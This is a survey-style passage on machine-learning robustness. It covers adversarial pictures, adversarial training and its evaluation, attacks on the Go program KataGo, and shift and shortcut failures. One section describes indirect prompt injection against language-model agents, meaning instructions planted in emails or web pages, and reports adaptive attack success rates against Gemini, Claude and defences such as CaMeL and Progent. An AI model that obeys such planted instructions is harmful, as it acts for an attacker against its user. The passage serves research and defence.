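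Szegedy and colleagues did something similar with deep networks for photographs later that year. They searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choice, and made a network classify a series of different pictures as ostriches. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks with a different number of layers, or networks trained on a separate part of the data. This transfer between models lets an attacker create altered pictures using their own network, then use them against one whose weights are secret.

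These attackers gave their numbers directly to the model. A camera in the street sees an object from changing distances and angles and in changing light, which might spoil a computed change. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues therefore computed a pattern that worked across many photographs of a sign and put it on a real stop sign as black and white stickers (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2018). The classifier gave the wrong answer they had chosen in 100% of the laboratory pictures and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

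That classifier received pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas a car must first find the sign in the scene. In 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested stickered signs from an early version of the study and found that standard object detectors still recognised them. The original researchers then designed signs to fool detectors, and one detector, YOLOv2, missed them in more than 85% of the video frames in a laboratory test. None of these experiments tested a complete car, which captures a sign in many successive frames and may also have a map.

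### Training against an attack

Adversarial training, the defence that researchers have studied most, applies the attack to the training pictures themselves. Madry and colleagues gave it its standard form in 2017:

min over w of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε of L( f(x + r), y ) ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the highest loss that an attacker can cause by making a permitted change r to a picture x with label y. The minimum represents the developer's search for weights w that make this worst loss as small as possible on average. Ordinary training omits the maximum and minimises the loss on x itself.

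Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with a short attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use these steps for CIFAR-10:

1. Start from a random change in which no pixel value moves by more than 8/255.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and move each value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
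3. Wherever the total change to a value now exceeds 8/255, cut it back to 8/255.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has made ten steps.
5. Use the altered pictures, with their original labels, for one ordinary update of the weights.

A value can cross its whole permitted range in eight steps of 2/255, so ten steps are enough for every value to reach whichever end does more damage. The program has to repeat the attack at every update because each update changes the weights, and so changes which alterations are most damaging. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, each update therefore takes nine times as much computation as in ordinary training.

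Their loss function also balances clean accuracy against robust accuracy. It adds the loss on the clean picture to 5 times a measure of how much the attack changes the network's output. They chose the factor of 5, and a higher factor would favour robustness more.

The effectiveness of adversarial training depends on the attack used to generate the training examples. Training with a single large step can produce a network that resists single-step attacks but fails when an attacker takes many small steps. Madry and colleagues argued that the many-step attack comes close to finding the worst inputs that any gradient-following method can find, because searches from different random starts ended at similarly high losses. Their evidence does not rule out that other kinds of search could find worse inputs.

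### How weak attacks make defences look strong

Adversarial training is slow, so many researchers looked for faster defenses. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel value to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced levels before passing it to the network. A tiny change to a pixel value then usually has no effect on the rounded value, so the gradient with respect to the pixels is zero almost everywhere. An attack that follows the gradient stays where it started, and the developer measures a robust accuracy equal to the clean accuracy, say 95%.

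The rounding in this example hides the gradient, but an attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing the gradient. The levels lie 17/255 apart, so a change of at most 8/255 can push almost any value across a rounding boundary in one of the two directions. The rounded value then jumps by 17/255, about twice what the attacker was allowed to change, so the defence can enlarge the attack.

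*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference that year, all of which claimed to resist white-box attackers. Seven relied on gradients being missing, random or numerically useless. The paper's attacks overcame six of the seven completely and one partly. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Madry and colleagues did not depend on this effect and kept 47% accuracy under changes of up to 0.031 (8/255) to each pixel value.

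Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, tested 13 more defences from leading conferences. All 13 broke, with accuracy under attack of roughly 0%, according to *Deep Learning*, Carlini's slides for a talk. The slides also note that practice had improved, because researchers now always published their code and at least attempted adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Even so, existing techniques or better settings of an existing attack were enough to break most of the 13 defences. One critic quoted in the slides faulted the paper for this lack of new attacks. But because the attacks already existed, the developers of the defences could have found most of these failures themselves.

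One reason they did not is that a developer who stops the search early gets a higher score, and no one can tell from the score that a better search exists.

### A standard attack and a leaderboard

In 2020 Croce and Hein tried to remove the developer's influence over the attack. Their program, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings, and a picture counts as robust only if the network gets it right under all of them. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to those fixed settings, to automatic checks that each search has run its course, and to the variety of the attacks:

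- One follows the gradient of the usual training loss and adjusts its own step size.
- Another works in the same way but aims at particular wrong classes, with a loss that stays the same when a network multiplies all its scores by a constant. Very large or very small scores can otherwise ruin the gradient.
- A third looks for the nearest point at which the network would switch to a particular wrong class.
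- The fourth changes randomly placed squares in the picture and keeps whatever helps. It uses no gradients, so a defence cannot stop it by hiding them.

The RobustBench leaderboard ranks published networks by their accuracy under this test. *RobustBench* (2021) argues for a common test because evaluations often contain errors that lead researchers to overestimate robustness. The organisers also restrict which models they admit, to exclude defences that only disable gradient-based attacks.

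Developers can fit their defences to a fixed test such as AutoAttack. RobustBench therefore invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, which its documentation describes as complementary to AutoAttack. Even strong general attacks can miss failures that other attacks find. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which studies attacks that change only a few pixels, a new attack broke 455 CIFAR-10 test cases that an existing one missed, and the existing one broke 263 that the new one missed. Running only one of them would have overstated robust accuracy.

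### The best results and their cost

Measured this way, progress has been slow. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 stood at 70.69% and then 71.07% before their own network reached 73.71% in 2024. Amini and colleagues raised the record to 75.28%, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%, by adding operators to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal values. Their network is still the most robust one in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), which notes that the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024. The record is a large improvement on the 47% of 2018, but attackers who make nearly invisible changes can still defeat the best network on about one picture in four, even on this simple task.

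Bunzel wanted to measure how much making a network robust lowers its clean accuracy. Papers on robust networks usually report their clean accuracy but not that of an ordinary network. Bunzel took all 186 robust networks in four RobustBench rankings and subtracted the clean accuracy of ordinary networks from theirs. One comparison uses the best ordinary network on record. Another uses an ordinary network of the same design, or of a related design where nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Bunzel also gives the averages for exact matches alone.

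| Task and permitted change | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary network | Gap to same or related design | Gap to same design only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ up to 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 up to 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ up to 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
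| ImageNet, L∞ up to 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

The gaps are in percentage points. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, about a third of the gap to the best ordinary network disappears when the networks compared have the same design, so that third comes from weaker designs, not from robustness. Robust networks lose more accuracy on harder tasks. The most robust CIFAR-100 network has 75.13% clean accuracy and 44.78% robust accuracy, and the most robust ImageNet network has 78.80% and 62.12%.

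The averages include networks from as early as 2018, and the best recent ones do better. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks under the 8/255 limit average 93.65% clean accuracy. In Bunzel's figures, ordinary networks of the designs most common in that ranking reach about 95 to 96%, which suggests a loss of accuracy closer to 2 points than 8. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust networks rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024.

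Bunzel overstates how well the comparison of matched designs isolates the effect of adversarial training. The figures for ordinary networks come from other people's papers, with different training recipes. Of the 184 networks that Bunzel could match, 94 were matched only to a related design. In the largest ranking, 26.5% of the robust networks trained on extra data. Extra data tends to raise clean accuracy, so comparing those networks with ordinary ones that had none probably understates how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

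These gaps are consistent with both sides of the dispute over whether robustness and accuracy conflict in principle. Tsipras and colleagues would expect a gap to remain however good the training becomes, while Yang and colleagues would expect better methods to close it. The gap on CIFAR-10 has shrunk, which so far favours the second view, but nobody has closed it under the 8/255 limit.

### A ceiling, and pictures that people misread

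Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computing power alone would solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial pictures, which image generators of varying quality had produced. They then fitted a formula to the resulting losses. With pictures of perfect quality, it reads:

L = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from their results. As the network and the data grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and E remains. According to the formula, accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching the human level, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. Their own record network took more than 10²¹ operations,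 so reaching the human level would take up to a billion times as many.

The formula did help in practice, by showing that the previous record holder had used too large a network for its computing budget. A network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained with the same budget on more pictures, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about one percentage point more than the larger one.

To find out why a ceiling might exist, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test pictures that the record network got wrong. The team counted a picture as valid if two of the four raters named the right class or one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, and some of these no longer showed any clear object. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network, because the attack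 had made, say, a horse look like another animal.

This result undermines an assumption behind the test. As Goodfellow and Papernot explained, small norm balls are useful for testing only if every picture inside a ball belongs to the same class. With changes of up to 8/255 on such small pictures, that is false for at least 7% of the test set. To score 100%, a network would have to give the official label to pictures in which people see something else. A perfect score is therefore the wrong target, and a score far above the human level would be suspicious.

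Invalid pictures explain only part of the failure. The record network's robust accuracy of 73.71% is 26.29 points short of perfect, and invalid pictures account for 7.27 of those points. With those pictures removed, the network scores 79.49%, while the researchers estimate that people would score 96.46%. This comparison is rough. It assumes that people would get every picture right that the network got right, which may overstate the human score. It also removes invalid pictures only from the network's errors, which necessarily raises the network's score. The attack targeted the network and not the people, and the human panel was only three colleagues. The predicted ceiling and the human score are both near 90%, but this agreement could be a coincidence, since the formula extrapolates far beyond the networks that the team trained.

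### A superhuman Go program

The board game Go allows attacks to be tested without an arbitrary limit on changes to pixels, because an attacker may play any legal move and the rules decide who has won. KataGo, a freely available program that plays far better than any person, learned by playing millions of games against itself, so throughout its training it faced an opponent trying to beat it. If great skill and practice against an adversary were enough to make a system robust, KataGo should have been robust.

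In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. An early version won by exploiting a technical point in the scoring rules used for computer games, and Go players objected that this was hardly a defeat. The researchers then found a more serious weakness. Their program leads KataGo to build a group of stones in a ring, and KataGo fails to detect that the opponent is about to capture the whole group. The program won more than 97% of its games this way against KataGo at superhuman settings.

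The attacking program is not good at Go in general, and amateurs can beat it. Its method also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, much as pictures altered to fool one network can fool others. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method and used it to beat superhuman programs without help from a computer during the games.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that repair and two others. One alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo against them, for several rounds. The other replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, the design behind current language models. Some of the repaired programs resisted the attacks already known, but none withstood an attacker newly trained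 against it. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring of stones.

As with the published image defences, a repair stops the attacks it was built on, but an attack designed against the repair succeeds. The failures in Go are harder to blame on how they are measured, because both sides agree on what counts as a loss, and KataGo does lose. The experiments do not show how often such positions would arise between players who are not looking for them, but KataGo's overwhelming record in ordinary play suggests that they are rare.

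### Language models that read other people's text

Developers increasingly connect language models to email, calendars and web browsers so that the models can act as agents for a user. This lets an outsider attack a model by placing instructions in a message or page that it will read, a method called indirect prompt injection. Researchers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted. As in experiments with pictures, a low rate may mean only that the attack was weak.

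*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences with attacks adapted to each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the attack success rates in most of the original evaluations were near zero.

Some months earlier, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had described the same problem from a developer's side in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They ran three automated attack methods against Gemini 2.0 without defences. In every setting, at least one of the three succeeded on more than 70% of the test cases. They then trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks paired with the correct behaviour. A fixed set of 1,799 old attack prompts succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 but only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. But when the team let the attack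 methods adapt to the new model, the best one still succeeded 94.6% of the time in one of two scenarios. They acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the adaptive test.

The training reduced the attacks' average success rate across the three methods and two scenarios from 89.4% to 42.1%, the reduction of about 47 points that the team reports. But this average overstates how well the defence works, as average accuracy does for a picture classifier, because an attacker will choose the method that works best. The highest success rate of any method fell from 99.8% to 53.6% in the email scenario, but only from 100% to 94.6% in the calendar scenario, which the training examples had not covered.

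Adding a warning to the text given to the model reduced the attack success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. On Gemini 2.0, the warning alone had reduced it to 10.8%. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning probably fits their simple test setting too closely, and that it could hinder users who want to share private information. They also found that adversarial training caused no loss of general ability, and Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models on a public ranking. Bunzel, by contrast, measured a loss for image networks. The two findings are compatible because Gemini's training made attacks less successful but left its robustness far below its ordinary performance.

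Shi and colleagues found that successive versions of Gemini since early 2024 became much more capable without a similar gain in resistance to prompt injection, and that models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites results that Anthropic published for its model Claude Opus 4.5 in programming tasks. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The observed 63.0% implies that some cases resist attack much better than others. Both 4.7% and 63.0% correctly measure the model's robustness, but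 against attackers with different resources.

### Restricting what an agent can do

Some newer defences are designed to work even if an attacker misleads the model. Ordinary software outside the model checks each action, such as sending an email or moving money, and blocks any that its rules do not permit. An attacker who misleads the model must therefore still reach the goal through permitted actions.

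Narisetty and colleagues summarise the developers' own results for two such systems. With CaMeL, an agent completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test under attack, compared with 84% without the defence, and no injection covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL's developers also demonstrated ways information could still leak. Progent, which checks each use of a tool against a list of privileges, reduced the attack success rate in the same test from 39.9% to 1.0%.

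These figures come mostly from fixed sets of attacks, which had misled earlier developers. Narisetty and colleagues therefore tested Progent with an adaptive attack, one designed to get around it, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and three kinds of task. Without the defence, the standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time on average. With Progent, the standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and the adaptive attack 2.6%. But Progent also reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to the model.

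An adaptive attack that does worse than a standard one is probably a poor attack. The researchers suggest that the changes aimed at the defence may have made the agent less likely to obey. They tested only one hand-made design, on one weak model. In one of the three kinds of task, no attack succeeded with or without the defence, so any difference in the averages comes from the other two. The researchers work for a company that builds such security tools, and the study has not been peer-reviewed. The result is encouraging, but a stronger attacker could overturn it.

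Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, report the opposite outcome for agents that operate websites. They tested detectors that look for injected content, guards that compare each proposed action with the user's task, and extra instructions to the agent. The attacker knew how each defence worked and could refine each attack over up to ten rounds. They counted an attack as successful only when the agent completed the attacker's goal. On average, attacks succeeded in 91.87% of cases across ten defence configurations for agents that see only the screen, and in 91.99% across eleven for agents that also read the page's code.

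The defences that Zhang and colleagues broke depend on judging whether something looks harmful or out of place, and those judgements can be wrong, as a classifier's can. Progent's final check applies fixed rules, though a language model writes some of them. This difference may explain why the two studies disagree, but they also used different agents, tasks and attackers. Finding out would require an attack on Progent or CaMeL as persistent as the one on the web agents.

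### Do real attackers work this way?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) questioned the premise of most picture experiments, that an attacker must keep every pixel change nearly invisible. They struggled to find a real attacker with that constraint. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over. Someone who wants to get forbidden pictures past a filter can usually choose which picture to send, so they only need to find one that the filter gets wrong without any alteration.

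The figures for CIFAR-10 lend some support to this objection. The most robust network has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, so an attacker who may use any ordinary picture would find an error after about 16 tries on average. The best ordinary network has a clean accuracy of 99.5%, so the same attacker would need about 200 tries. A developer who expects this attacker would therefore make the attack easier by choosing the robust network.

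Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues added observations from industry in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2022). One of their case studies covers a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. The pages that got past it mostly used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. They argue that researchers should consider the resources an attack requires and whether an easier one would work.

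Defenders of the small-change experiments can reply that the failures carry over to real attackers even if the setting is artificial. A network that fails when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255 also fails against anyone who may do that and more. The Go and language-model experiments strengthen this reply because the systems also failed when attackers could make any legal move, or write any text in the place they controlled. Simple tricks that work without gradients are further evidence of brittleness.

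A network's resistance to small changes to every pixel is little evidence that it will resist large changes to a few. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that several networks hardened against the usual L∞ or L2 changes kept less than 10% robust accuracy under the most effective attacks, which could alter only 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture. A network trained against changes to few pixels kept more than 30%. The rise from 47% to 75.28% on the standard test is therefore progress against one precisely defined attacker, and a developer concerned about a different attacker has to repeat the experiment for that one.

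## Experiments with shifted and noisy inputs

Inputs can also change without an attacker. An animal may stand in front of an unusual background, a clinic may buy a new camera, or a user may word a question differently. Researchers measure how much such changes reduce accuracy by testing a model on ordinary data and then on data that differ in a known way. Accuracy often drops because the model relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general.

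### How a shortcut fails

Suppose a model must choose between two equally common answers and can use two features. In the training data, a shortcut points to the right answer 95% of the time and a genuine feature does so 85% of the time. For any given right answer, the two features err independently. The shortcut is right and the genuine feature wrong in 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25%. The most accurate rule therefore follows the shortcut whenever the two disagree, and it scores 95%. If the shortcut later points to the right answer only 10% of the time, the same rule scores 10%, while a rule using only the genuine feature would still score 85%.

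An ordinary test set doesn't reveal the problem, because the shortcut works as well there as in training. A developer who compared the two features on that test set would find the shortcut ten points more accurate and prefer it. Adding a second genuine feature can help. If it is also right 85% of the time, independently of the others, the best rule becomes a majority vote among the three. This rule scores 96.5% in training and 74.8% after the shift, which is 1.5 points better than the shortcut alone on the old data and about 65 points better on the new.

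Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures of deep networks come from learning shortcuts, rules that work on data like the training data but fail under other conditions. In their simplest example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the objects appeared elsewhere. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: the object's shape, its position, and the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. People expect the network to use shape, but the training data gave it no reason to prefer shape over the other two. The design of a convolutional network would have ruled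 out the position shortcut, so what a network learns depends on its design as well as its data.

Because cows in photographs usually stand on grass, a network may learn to rely on the grass as a shortcut and fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Standard networks also rely heavily on texture, and they classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced *Waterbirds*, a widely used test that turns the cow problem into a controlled experiment. Researchers paste pictures of waterbirds and landbirds onto photographs of water or land, which gives four groups. In the usual training set, about 95% of the birds have the matching background. A model that used only the background would score about 95% on such pictures but get every bird in the two rare groups wrong. Researchers therefore report worst-group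 accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it is lowest.

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) applied this test to CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of pictures and written descriptions. CLIP recognised 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water. It recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water, but 70.1% of the same waterbirds on land.

In the hardest version of the test, every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land. Bird and background therefore predict the label equally well, so the training set does not show which one should determine it. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) nevertheless reports a worst-group accuracy above 90%, which is, to the researchers' knowledge, the first such result. They found that models such as CLIP represent a scene roughly as the sum of a foreground part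 and a background part, and they used synthetic pictures to train a model to leave out the background part. The researchers thus supplied the missing information through the synthetic pictures, by deciding that the background should not matter.

In natural photographs, it is harder to show that the background causes a model's errors. A test called CounterAnimals sorts photographs of animals by whether the background is common or unusual for the species, and CLIP models do worse on the unusual ones. When *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) removed the background cue, the gap between the two groups hardly changed for two large CLIP models, staying at about 10% and 6%. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes such errors mainly to unusual viewpoints, differences in size and confusion between similar animals. These other changes often accompany an unusual background, whereas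 pasting the same bird onto two backgrounds changes only the background.

### Equal test scores, unequal networks

In the worked example, the most accurate rule is the problem, so every well-trained model would fail in the same way. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem, called underspecification, in which several rules fit the training data equally well and the one a network learns depends on chance.

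To demonstrate it, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on a much larger collection of pictures. The BiT copies shared that first stage of training and differed only in the second. All the copies then classified ordinary ImageNet pictures, heavily corrupted versions of them, and pictures from ObjectNet, a collection showing familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

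| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (spread) | BiT: mean accuracy (spread) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread is the standard deviation in accuracy between copies, in percentage points. The ResNet-50 copies have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, but their spread is about 20 times as wide on pixelated pictures. The random choice of test pictures cannot explain this, because with 50,000 pictures it would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. A developer could not have used the ordinary ImageNet test to pick the copies that do better on corrupted pictures, because a copy's accuracy on one had no clear relation to its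 accuracy on the other.

Copies of a network with the same average accuracy can also err on different pictures. Two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 50.9% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 24.5% of the ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. Some of this increase is expected because networks that are wrong more often have more ways to disagree.

The same problem appeared in a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten networks that differed only in the random starting point of their last training stage. The networks' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test set, and the smaller number of photographs from that camera type is unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007).

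Underspecification explains the differences between copies but not the losses they share. All 50 ResNet-50 copies lost more than half of their accuracy on heavily pixelated pictures, and the random seed changed the result by only a few percentage points. The differences matter most to a developer who has to guarantee a minimum level of performance, because one copy passing a stress test does not show that the next copy trained by the same recipe will pass.

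### Corrupted and re-collected test sets

The corrupted pictures in that experiment come from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. They took the standard ImageNet test pictures and applied 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and pixelation, at five levels of severity. The score compares a network with AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. For each type of corruption, it divides the sum of the network's error rates at the five levels by the same sum for AlexNet:

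CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

If a network's error rates on one type are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60% and AlexNet's are 60, 75, 80, 90 and 95%, the CE is 200/400, or 50%. This means the network made half as many errors as AlexNet, not that it got half the pictures wrong. The mean corruption error is the average CE over the 15 types, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error rates keeps the types that are hard for every network from dominating this average. But the average hides large differences between types. In the results of D'Amour and colleagues, ResNet-50's accuracy was 60.7% under the strongest brightness change and 9.1% under the strongest contrast change.

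Recht and colleagues (2019) tested existing networks on new pictures that had not been deliberately altered. They gathered 10,000 of them by following ImageNet's original collection procedure as closely as they could. The networks scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures than on the original ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, sampling error with that many pictures is about 1.4 points, so the two collections must have differed.

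Gains in accuracy on the old pictures came with slightly larger gains on the new ones. This is evidence against the suspicion that years of competition had fitted networks to the old test set, because the newest networks should then have lost the most accuracy on the new pictures. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were a little harder.

Engstrom and colleagues found in 2020 that much of this difficulty came from how the new pictures had been selected. Both collections relied on the share of workers in a small group who confirmed that a picture showed the named object. With few workers this share is noisy, so a hard picture can get a high share by luck. If the new pool contains more hard pictures, more of them will be selected at the same measured share. Correcting for this effect left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points in their analysis unexplained. The networks did make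 more errors on the new pictures, but this is weak evidence that they do worse on new pictures of equal difficulty.

WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, collects shifts that occur in practice. Its ten datasets include photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, satellite pictures from later years, tissue slides from new hospitals and product reviews by new customers. Networks trained in the ordinary way did substantially worse on the new sources than on familiar ones. These tests are closer to real use than tests on blurred pictures, but their results are harder to interpret because cameras in two forests differ in light, plants, distance and animals at once.

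### When old accuracy predicts new accuracy

Miller and colleagues (2021) compared many models' accuracy on old and new data. When they plotted each model as a point, with both axes stretched near 0% and 100%, the points often lay close to a straight line. This happened with several variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, satellite images and wildlife camera photos. In such cases, a developer who has fitted the line to other models can predict a model's accuracy on the new data from its ordinary test score.

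The line fails in several known cases. Miller and colleagues found a weaker relation for some artificial corruptions and for tissue slides from new hospitals. D'Amour and colleagues found almost no relation among copies of the same network, whose ordinary scores differed too little to predict their scores after a shift. In 2022 Teney and colleagues reported real datasets in which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on new data. The worked example has the same pattern, since the shortcut scores 95% before the shift and 10% after it, while the single genuine feature scores 85% both times. An upward line suggests that whatever improves ordinary accuracy mostly keeps working after the shift, but this has to be checked for each kind of shift.

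Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on the new data minus the accuracy that the line predicts. If the line predicts 60% and a model scores 65%, its effective robustness is 5 points. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) calculated this for 89 models. For each class, the researchers ranked pictures by how strongly they showed a shortcut, such as a typical background, and compared accuracy at the top and bottom of the ranking. CLIP's effective robustness fell significantly when the researchers trained a new final layer for it on ImageNet. Adversarially trained networks had the lowest effective robustness of all, so training them to resist tiny pixel changes had not removed their reliance on the usual background.

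Models such as CLIP differ from older networks in several respects, so it was at first unclear why they lie above the line. Fang and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes: the amount of training data, its variety, written descriptions used during training, written descriptions used at test time, and the loss function. To isolate the effect of language, they trained networks on ImageNet pictures with the captions people had originally given them. These networks were about as robust as ones trained on the usual labels. The variety of the training pictures was the main cause, and the other four factors contributed little or nothing.

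This result fits the majority vote in the worked example, in which more genuine evidence outweighs a shortcut. It also fits BiT's 55.5% accuracy on heavily pixelated pictures, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50, although BiT is also larger, so its training data may not explain the whole difference. Another possibility is that varied training data already include examples of the shifted conditions, so that a network trained on thousands of snowy streets does not have to generalise from sunny ones.

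Training on web data has its own weaknesses. *From What to How* (2025) identified more than 220 failure cases in CLIP models. CLIP resisted misleading visual associations better than simpler linear classifiers, but was much worse with text in images and with ambiguous words, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. Larger CLIP models did consistently better.

### Training methods designed for shift

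Many researchers have proposed training methods meant to help models work on data from new sources, for example by penalising features that work in one source but not in another. DomainBed, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), tested whether these methods beat ordinary training. Each experiment trains a model on several sources, such as photographs, drawings and cartoons, and tests it on one left out of training. Every method uses the same network and tries the same number of hyperparameter settings. Under these conditions, none of the specialised methods beat ordinary training by more than a percentage point on average. Earlier papers had often compared a carefully tuned new method with a poorly tuned old one.

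DomainBed also drew attention to the choice of hyperparameters. A developer who chooses them by accuracy on the new source can no longer use it to test the model on unseen data, but choosing them using only the old sources may favour a model that relies on a shortcut. WILDS reported a similar result on more realistic data, where the special methods of the time did not close the gap between performance on familiar and shifted data. Later work on DomainBed did find improvements over ordinary training, notably from averaging a network's weights from different stages of training.

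Special methods do better when developers know which shift to expect. On *Waterbirds*, for instance, they can give the rare groups more weight in training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested whether such gains hold when the mixture of species within the rare group changes. Worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most existing methods. It fell by about 34.7% for one that had done slightly better than the researchers' method on the original test. The researchers' method kept its accuracy, but they had designed it for this kind of change.

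Another remedy is to break the association in the data. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a detector that learns to separate birds from backgrounds with only 287 hand-labelled examples. The remedy therefore needs little hand-labelling, but somebody must first suspect that the model is relying on the background.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 networks and found that adversarial training usually improved resistance to random changes in the input more than methods designed for that purpose did, with some loss of accuracy on clean inputs. This is plausible because theory links errors on noisy inputs to nearby adversarial examples.

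### Reworded questions and changed numbers

Researchers test language models by changing something in a question that should not affect how well a model answers it, and in 2024 such changes often lowered scores sharply. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K, a standard collection of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to 13% lower, while the leading GPT and Claude models scored nearly the same. Scores tended to fall further for models more likely to reproduce the old problems, which suggests that these models had partly memorised the old problems.

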